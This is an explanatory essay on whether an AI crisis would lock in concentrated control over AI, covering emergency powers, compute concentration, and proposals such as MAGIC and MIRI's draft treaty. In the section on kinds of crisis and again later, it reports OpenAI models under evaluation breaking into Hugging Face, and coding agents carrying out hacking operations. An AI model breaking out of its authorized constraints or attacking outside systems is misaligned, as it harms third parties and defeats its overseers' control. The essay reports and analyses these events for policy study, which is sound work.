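# Whether an AI crisis would lock in concentrated control over AI

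## What the question is and what it depends on

Emergency consolidation is the transfer of decisions about AI models, or the chips that run them, to fewer decision-makers on the grounds that a crisis requires it. The new decision-maker could be a government, a military, a single company or an international body. Some researchers fear that such a transfer would end in lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, lists takeover by the people who control advanced AI as a separate danger from the better-known one of takeover by the AI itself.

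An emergency is only one way that control over AI could become concentrated. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs also describe how a company or country could pull ahead gradually, or rapidly once AI begins to improve itself. In an emergency, someone decides to transfer control and signs an order, and people who might otherwise have refused go along with it.

### Models, weights and compute

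A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and no model remains one for long. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) adopts the British government's nearly identical 2024 definition, which covers general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work at least as well as the most advanced models of the day.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, can run the model. Weights are hard to control because someone can carry them out of a building on a disk, and a developer who publishes them cannot get them back. Chips are easier to control because they are expensive, use a lot of power, and fill data centers that are visible in satellite images. Leicht's *Locked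 Down* contrasts AI with encryption software, which escaped the US government's attempts to restrict it in the "Crypto Wars" because there was so little for the government to control. AI depends on centralized infrastructure, and on investors and officials who can withdraw their support.

A few companies own most of the infrastructure that AI runs on. In *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

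AI computing hardware is also concentrated in few places. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States, and estimates their share of the world's AI compute in December 2026 at 46%, with a margin of error from 30% to 79%. The biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of measurement. OpenAI's entire operation used the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so an official who wanted to stop their models could approach either the developer or the hardware's owner. In June 2026 a US order took two frontier models offline. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who describe the order as the first use of export controls against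 access to a running model.

This concentration has limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If so, an order to those five developers would leave most of the chips running other organizations' software. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the US government cannot simply order them to stop using their chips.

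### Three kinds of crisis

An AI crisis is an event or discovery involving AI that leads a government to consider measures outside its ordinary procedures. A crisis can be much less severe than a catastrophe, a term that *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses only for death, injury or damage on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse.

Some crises are accidents. The gravest kind is loss of control. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines this as models departing so far from their authorized constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

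Other crises are attacks by people using AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on which incidents would move governments to act, gives two examples from computer security. In 2025, an Anthropic coding agent carried out most of a hacking operation for human operators before Anthropic partly disrupted it. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies.

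A crisis can also begin with a feared capability that has not yet done harm. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. This consultation was already a small shift in who makes such decisions, though no disaster had occurred.

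This last case fits poorly into published classifications of AI crises. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure, such as a simultaneous breakdown of the major AI providers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes: loss of control, power concentration, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. It favors scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. It also treats power concentration as a crisis that governments must respond to, whereas the worry about emergency consolidation is that the response to some other crisis would concentrate power.

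The kind of crisis matters because it affects what officials focus on. The obvious target is the developer after an accident, and access to AI after an attack, including whether anyone may publish model weights. If officials fear a particular capability, secrecy becomes more important to them, which favors limiting control to a small group.

Much of the debate is about warning shots, AI incidents serious enough to alarm governments but not so large that they can no longer respond. AI Impacts, a research group, also records an older definition that counts only global catastrophes. The essayist Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since an incident that alarms one person can look to another like a minor bug with an easy patch. The short essay *Warning shots* questions whether governments need one, and points to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential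 governments understood before any had been detonated. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists could estimate the force of a bomb in advance, and nobody has an equally good method for estimating the danger of the next AI model.

### Four links

The claim that an AI crisis would lock in concentrated control joins four claims that could each be true or false:

1. A crisis occurs, and governments treat it as an emergency.
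2. Control over models or compute moves to fewer hands.
3. That control outlasts the emergency.
4. Nobody who lives under it can undo it any longer.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general case for assessing each step in such a chain separately, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For instance, a well-documented example of a government seizing control is not evidence that the control would be permanent.

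The signs are mixed on whether governments would treat an AI incident as an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so someone would have to decide during the incident.

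Several pressures in a crisis favor moving control to fewer hands. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes", and they hope this will make international agreement possible. But the same conditions make it at least as easy for one leader to act alone. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated government crisis powers against a library of scenarios. The only powers that the worst scenarios required and less severe ones did not were powers to contain compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. They rated just 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, so the result is only suggestive. It does fit the intuition that the more severe the crisis, the more the response consists of taking control of AI systems and infrastructure.

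Control that outlasts the emergency would follow a familiar pattern called the ratchet, in which government power grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. Leicht already sees this pattern in US policy, where officials overreach and then partly retreat, but "something usually sticks".

The last link, lock-in, requires much more than control that outlasts an emergency. Such control can continue for decades and still end with an election, a court ruling or a mutiny. Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI might prevent such endings, including that rulers may no longer need human soldiers and officials.

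### Persistent, entrenched and irreversible control

Control is persistent if ordinary politics could end it but has not. Britain's income tax is a mild example. Parliament brought it back in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament keeps doing.

Control is entrenched if it can be ended but only with great difficulty, often because people who benefit from it can veto the change. For example, abolishing the Electoral College, which chooses the US president, would require approval from two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and the Electoral College gives some states extra weight in presidential elections.

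There is no such way to undo something irreversible. In 1965 Liverpool's council flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir. The council apologized forty years later, but no vote could bring the village back. Irreversible control over people is much harder to find than an irreversible act like this. Many regimes that looked permanent have fallen, which is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting the fourth link.

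Whether control is entrenched or irreversible depends on what counts as a real chance of reversing it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence and realistic mechanisms for restoring it, so a right of appeal that exists only on paper would not count. Stead and Hobbs use "structurally entrenched" to describe power that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, which this section would call irreversible.

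### An illustration with invented numbers

Two people can agree on every probability and still give very different answers, because one is talking about concentrated control that outlasts the emergency and the other about concentrated control that nobody can undo. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a crisis that governments treat as an emergency is 0.8. If that happens, the probability that control moves to fewer hands is 0.6. If control does move, the probability that it outlasts the emergency is 0.5, and if it does, the probability that nobody can undo it is 0.2. The probability of persistent control is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24%, and the probability of irreversible control is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, or about 5%.

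Halving any one of the four numbers halves the answer. A shift of 0.1, however, matters far more at the last link than at the first:

| Link | Invented probability | Whole chain if 0.1 lower | Whole chain if 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis becomes an emergency | 0.8 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Control moves to fewer hands | 0.6 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Control outlasts the emergency | 0.5 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
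| Nobody can undo it | 0.2 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The last link in the chain also has the least historical evidence, so reasonable people can differ about its probability by much more than 0.1. If it is 0.05, the overall probability is 1.2%, and if it is 0.6, the overall probability is 14.4%. Certainty that an emergency is coming would raise the original estimate only to 6%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier links holding. People tend to judge each link by itself, which gives the wrong answer when one cause affects all four. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.02; if it is fast, they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.38. Their averages are the numbers in the table. But the probability that all four links hold is about 0.2% in the slow case and 19% in the fast one, so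 the overall probability is nearly 10%, twice the result of multiplying the averages. If the first three links have held, progress is probably fast, which makes the fourth more likely too.

Dependence can also lower the answer. A heavy-handed seizure might provoke courts, legislators and rival companies into taking the power back, so that less control lasts when more is transferred. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying risk factors as though one formula fitted every pathway. The chain above includes only one crisis, but Leicht expects control to build up over many small ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

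### The three main views

One view is that a crisis would give the executive branch lasting control, because officials would withdraw only some of their emergency restrictions. Leicht comes close to this view. Another is that central control is worth having for safety, either in an international monopoly or in a US-led allied project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied project of this kind and concedes that it would cut the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Others expect control to stay divided or return to its earlier holders, since governments can steer private companies to varying degrees without owning them. However, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cautions that such steering could come close to nationalization in practice.

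## The case that a crisis would give the executive lasting control

Some people who take AI risk very seriously expect the executive branch, meaning the president and the agencies under the president, to gain lasting control over AI. So do some libertarians who distrust state power in general. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the most detailed version of the argument in August 2026. He focused on the United States and explained how the control could become stable.

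### How restrictions accumulate

Leicht describes a process that begins without any law. Officials tell AI developers that they want a part in decisions that affect security. The developers agree, partly because they fear what officials would do otherwise and partly because their own models alarm them. For example, the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, a program for selected partners, and told OpenAI to hold off releasing its 5.6 series of models. When officials felt left out, they imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht thinks no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking. This amounts to de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval although no law requires it.

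Officials then consider several narrow fears. If a developer publishes a model's weights, someone can train away its safeguards. If the developer sells access online, a rival can train a competing model on its answers, a technique called distillation. A paying customer might find a way past the safeguards (a jailbreak), and a thief might copy the weights from a poorly guarded data center. Leicht considers all these worries fair. But companies can only reply that misuse is unlikely or would take time, and that will not satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician. So different parts of government add separate restrictions, until cloud companies need permission to host a model, developers need it to release one, and multinationals need it to send weights abroad.

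The officials who make these decisions may know little about AI. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) makes the related complaint that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

Leicht's example of a partial retreat is an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. David Sacks, a prominent adviser to President Trump, fought the original version but won only a short delay and a tighter limit on how long the government could consider new models. The order still gave the government an early look at those models, as intended.

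Presidents already have the legal tools to go much further. Leicht suggests reading the Defense Production Act and the main export rules to work out how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into a quasi-governmental body. Alan Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare that one set of those rules lets the Commerce Department require a license immediately by sending a company a letter. An emergency declaration makes many more powers available. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites a count of over 130, most of which require little more than the president's signature.

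Secrecy makes the restrictions harder to challenge. The executive order has the National Security Agency (NSA) define which models are a national security matter, and its threshold is secret, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. In early August the White House announced its framework for reviewing such models but classified the process itself, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

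Leicht expects this secrecy to reinforce itself. Once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to make AI policy, and nobody without a security clearance can check. Because they would see a model first, they could also delay it without banning it, by repeatedly extending the tests by a few days. There is some evidence against this part of the forecast. The government's civilian AI testing center, which Leicht says had seemed about to close, is back in use. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that it was still in the Commerce Department in late November.

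Leicht argues that AI differs from many other technologies because a government could use AI itself to keep control of it. New technologies normally become cheaper and spread, but a government with the most advanced models could use them to watch for developers who are catching up, monitor where chips go and what they do, and improve its own models fast enough to widen the gap. Leicht concludes that a lockdown "can be stable", without claiming that it will be.

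### Why the leading companies might not resist

Leicht expects little resistance from the leading AI companies because they and the government need each other. The government depends on them for its strategic edge and a rising stock market, and they will accept a lot of control to keep competing. Anthropic, which Leicht considers the leading developer, is especially unlikely to fight. It cares a lot about security, and the libertarians who would normally defend a company against the state dislike Anthropic. Developers who think they are close to superintelligence are also scared, and might be glad to hand over some responsibility.

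They also have a commercial motive not to oppose restrictions on open models, which compete with their own and whose weights anyone can download. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht pointed out that trillion-dollar companies base their revenue on selling exclusive models, and doubted that Americans would accept open models undercutting those companies every four months.

The evidence since then is mixed. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, complains that frontier companies rapidly advance their products and then pause to write letters asking others, usually governments, to deal with the consequences. These sound like the companies Leicht describes. But the government had tried earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so its relationship with the companies is less comfortable than this account implies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI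 safety backlash?*, describes industry insiders and political groups promoting the idea that AI is best left unregulated, and winning over several politicians and even the White House. Leicht expected loud opposition, but thought it would lose to officials alarmed by the models.

By late November Kornbluh complained that the government was doing too little. After months of incidents, President Trump still said that the US opposed "anything to control" the technology. This is evidence against a steady accumulation of control, but not against sudden interventions. An administration that opposes regulation can still order a model offline, as this one did in June.

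### Emergency powers without an emergency

The incidents that drive the process Leicht describes may not be necessary. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing concern about catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. If he is right, the first step in that process is easier than it looks, because officials would not have to wait for a crisis.

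*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development. Some lawmakers want kill switches for AI, but Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

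In an essay for the Civitas Institute, Frazier calls on Congress to create a mandatory vetting process for AI models, but argues that Congress's failure to act so far does not entitle the president to act alone. Londono (2026), another Cato writer, warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

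A president has already declared an emergency without a sudden crisis. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds that earlier presidents showed restraint. They declared emergencies in response to sudden events such as 9/11 and Hurricane Katrina, except when imposing economic sanctions. In 2019, however, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money, and said, "I didn't need to do this."

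A milder precedent in AI policy is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to test their models and report on them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, objected that this stretched the law beyond its text and history. The example supports Frazier's worry about premature use of such powers, but it counts against the expectation that they will last, because Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

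### An old demand for central control

Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, sees the current proposals as part of a recurring pattern. He thinks every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for central control, and that the reasons are always safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth. He mainly criticizes government ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, but several of his objections also apply to emergency control.

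One objection is that officials would have to decide which companies and technical methods to support, so companies would focus on pleasing officials. Another is that officials would use their control for unrelated purposes. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and fears that similar leverage over AI companies would influence their models' output. Thierer also expects central control to discourage private investment and experimentation, and so weaken the US against foreign competitors.

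This history is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis, because it shows that people often call for control without showing that they often get it. The internet, Thierer's main success story, developed largely without such control. His best example of entrenched control is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares for about four decades before Congress abolished it. Alfred Kahn, the economist who took charge of the board in the 1970s, had decided that it was so captured by the industry that only abolishing it would help.

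### The argument as premises

These writers would not all accept every step, but their arguments fit together roughly like this:

1. AI will keep producing incidents, or fears of incidents, that officials feel they must respond to.
2. The executive can respond fastest, using existing laws and informal pressure.
3. Neither the leading companies nor Congress will resist strongly enough to prevent this.
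4. When officials go too far, they withdraw only some of the restrictions.
5. Secrecy makes the remaining restrictions hard to challenge.
6. Whoever controls the most advanced AI can use it to stop others from getting anything comparable.

If officials withdraw only some of their restrictions, control persists, and secrecy could entrench it. Neither partial withdrawal nor secrecy makes control permanent, so the argument that it would be permanent relies on the claim that a government can use AI to police access to AI.

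Even the claim about partial withdrawal has exceptions, because a crisis can leave an executive with less power than before. All fifty US governors used sweeping emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) describes an unprecedented backlash from legislatures. Sixteen states have shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders now expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them.

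Congress can struggle to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. It voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The emergency ended only when Biden took office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one in 2025. Congress can also make matters worse by acting in a hurry, and Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act as an example.

The claim about policing access to AI explains why frontier AI might not spread to people outside the government's control, but not why voters could not replace the government, or why Congress or the courts could not make it relax the restrictions. The US government has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands for eighty years, and in that time elections have repeatedly changed who commands them. A lockdown of AI could work just as well against rival developers and still end after an election.

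Lock-in therefore requires the further premise that AI would also free the executive from political checks. Rozenshtein (2025) comes close to this premise in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, arguing that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI eliminates those constraints. Leicht warns of "self-entrenching power concentration" but thinks many small reforms could still disperse some of the power.

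### The printing press and the Crypto Wars

Leicht argues that control over AI could last, and contrasts AI with the printing press and the encryption software of the Crypto Wars. The printing press spread because no political authority was strong enough to stop it, and modern states are much stronger than early modern ones.

Leicht's example from the history of printing is the Holy Roman Empire, where hundreds of authorities competed, but England was more centralized. In 1557 the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near monopoly on printing, and a decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each in Oxford and Cambridge. Banned books still came from abroad and from secret presses, but licensing continued, with interruptions, until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695. So even an early modern state could partly control a powerful technology for more than a century,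 which helps Leicht's case. But the licensing ended by political decision, which is a reason to doubt that such control is permanent.

The Crypto Wars also involved hardware. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls while letting the government obtain the keys. The chip failed, even though hardware should have been easier to control than software. Its use was voluntary, few people wanted it, and a researcher found a flaw in it. Meanwhile technology companies lobbied against limits on exporting encryption, and opponents challenged those limits in court as restrictions on speech. The government relaxed most of them in 2000. If resistance mattered as much as the nature of the technology, the case for lasting executive control depends heavily on whether Leicht is right that AI companies will not resist. Opponents of the kill-switch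 bill already compare it to the Clipper Chip. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure.

Leicht's contrast with encryption works best for training frontier models, because that requires data centers officials can find. But published weights are about as easy to copy as encryption software, and Leicht expects that, without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open-source models on consumer hardware. Besides policing data centers, a government would then have to either stop people from publishing weights, including in China, where the leading open models come from, or stay so far ahead that older capabilities no longer mattered.

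### The risks are real

Leicht calls officials' moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and thinks the case for tighter security is too strong on its merits to attack directly. Frontier models have already broken into outside systems, and similar techniques could help people create new pathogens. Leicht expects malicious users to get hold of highly capable models eventually, and thinks no government will tolerate that. He would accept much more misuse in return for wider access to AI, but that is a value judgment, and people who expect catastrophic misuse will disagree.

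He also worries that central control would make AI less safe. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Under a lockdown, that job might go to an intelligence agency with less expertise and too much confidence, and outside researchers might never see the results.

Concentrated power is also harder to oppose if the dangers are real, because each restriction can be a reasonable answer to a clear risk. Leicht expects many people who fear concentrated power, perhaps including himself, to applaud the restrictions because somebody is finally acting.

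## The case for central control, including an international monopoly

Other people accept the dangers that Leicht describes but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if competition between companies and countries is likely to end in catastrophe, one authority should control the most dangerous AI work, and that governments may agree to this only during a crisis. Some want the authority to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, while others want it to prevent anyone from building it.

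### Early calls for national control

In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urged the president to use emergency powers over AI companies before any disaster had happened. Government-paid, non-voting directors would join the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. They could read every internal document about AI development and would have some say over whether projects suited national security. The order would expire after a year unless the directors found reasons to renew it. The article also raised the option of ignoring the Supreme Court in a true emergency, as Abraham Lincoln defied its chief justice in 1861. The expiry date would do little to restrain a president willing to defy the Court.

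Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growing alarm in Washington would lead to a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that a startup could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and thought superintelligence belonged under a government chain of command. He expected private companies to still do much of the work, as defense contractors do. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recounts.

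These American projects would aim to beat China. They might stop US companies from cutting corners to get ahead of one another, but they would not restrain developers abroad, who might hurry in response.

### Why control might have to be international

One careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster, because a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would endanger everyone, including people in countries that had banned it. Competition makes carelessness more likely. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that connecting AI to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more useful and more dangerous, so competing developers will favor unsafe designs.

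A country that stopped AI development by itself would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

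They also argue that delay would make control harder and more intrusive. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year, so the smallest group of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. The draft would start by monitoring any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. After four years of unrestricted research, the equivalent limit would be 16 ÷ 3⁴, or about a fifth of one H100. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so that limit would be within the range of an ordinary personal computer. Governments that act early could leave people's own computers alone, provided they also restrict research into more efficient methods.

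Defenders of central control argue that leaving AI to companies could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. An international halt would give governments time to decide who should have that power.

These arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of catastrophe. That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that uncontrolled development could be too dangerous to accept, and central control might be dangerous too.

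### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear technology in June 1946, ten months after it bombed Hiroshima. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a panel led by David Lilienthal wrote for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of its ideas.

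The panel concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop countries from making bombs if those countries ran their own nuclear plants, because power stations and bombs needed many of the same materials. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under license. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

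The panel also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would be an obvious warning and other countries would have plants of their own.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations (UN). Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The US would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also expected Western countries to dominate the Authority, and would not give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Soviet opposition in the Security Council ended any chance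 of adopting it.

*Harnessing AI Risk*, an appeal for global control of AI, blames the nuclear arms race on the Soviet Union's refusal of the 1946 American plan for international control. It leaves out that Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb program in August 1945, and that the plan asked the Soviet Union to stop while the US still had the only bombs. Even a demonstration as alarming as Hiroshima did not persuade the two countries to trust the same authority. The US and China are more evenly matched in AI than the US and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so neither would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, though both would have to give up something they already have.

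### A single laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only institution allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Nobody else could train a model using more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member countries would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would check that other members did the same. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that didn't join.

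MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable ones only after proving the initial models safe. It would share the benefits, such as new medicines, among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the US and a few other countries first imposing their own moratoriums, which would then become the basis for a treaty. They do not make the plan conditional on a crisis.

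The MAGIC proposal also includes no voting rules and no date or condition for ending the monopoly. This is a serious gap, because many countries are expected to join the moratorium but only a few to take part in the most advanced research. The scientists would work in separate groups under strict secrecy, with prison for leaks and a bar on similar work after they left. Most members would therefore have to trust a few insiders to say what MAGIC had built. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), say that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI, but it is hard to see how voters could oversee a laboratory that kept its most important results from most of its member governments.

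In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded, published a longer plan called *A Narrow Path*. It calls on countries to act immediately, without waiting for a crisis, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its environment. National regulators, independent of politicians, would license large models and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies. New international institutions would keep rivalry between countries from undoing the arrangement. Humanity would try to develop transformative AI under human control only after these steps, with a joint international laboratory doing some of the research. The plan aims to keep the restrictions in place for 20 years but does not set them to expire then.

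Independent regulators would be hard to create in China, where enforcement follows the Communist Party's priorities and local officials often protect companies that bring growth. During an anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. China accepts international inspections of civil nuclear sites, though, even though its nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party. An AI treaty might work better if it required similar inspections rather than independent regulators.

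Two years later, Miotti was campaigning for a ban, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would also impose a ban, and its terms are far more detailed than those in the proposals for MAGIC. Nobody could train a new model using more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further using more than 10²³ operations.

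Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better AI chips and more efficient training. These rules would affect university laboratories as well as the largest companies, though they would exempt narrower applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

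The US and China would form an Executive Council, and both would have to agree to every decision. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the Council could ignore. The Council could add members, but MIRI says it might "perhaps ultimately" consist of the same two countries, in which case most of the world would have no vote on the rules it lived under.

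To check compliance, inspectors would watch large training runs on site and track chips from the factory onward. US and Chinese intelligence agencies would also do their own checks, and members would have to protect whistleblowers. A country could face up to 20 short-notice inspections a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities that were developing superintelligence. An earlier draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relied more on a central international authority. The later version leaves much of the checking to the US and China, which would shift power from the central body to those two governments.

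The agreement would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and had agreed on methods for superintelligence. Governments might also require solutions to other problems, including concentrated power. But these conditions are only suggestions, and the agreement is designed to let either country block a relaxation even if every other government wanted it.

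Leaving would be difficult too. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. The ban on building superintelligence would still apply after it left, and other countries could attack its facilities if it tried. These terms follow from the agreement's purpose, which a right to leave and build superintelligence would defeat. Commenters on *New report*, the draft's announcement on the forum LessWrong, disagree about whether the draft has an exit plan. One replied that it creates a body able to change the rules.

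The draft treats emergency decisions more cautiously. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits on training, chips or research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both approved it. This reverses the usual pattern, in which emergency restrictions stay in place until someone decides to lift them.

MIRI says "an alarming crisis or near miss" could prompt governments to act, as could public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers. It does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They might begin with hotlines and warnings about large training runs and work up to enforceable limits.

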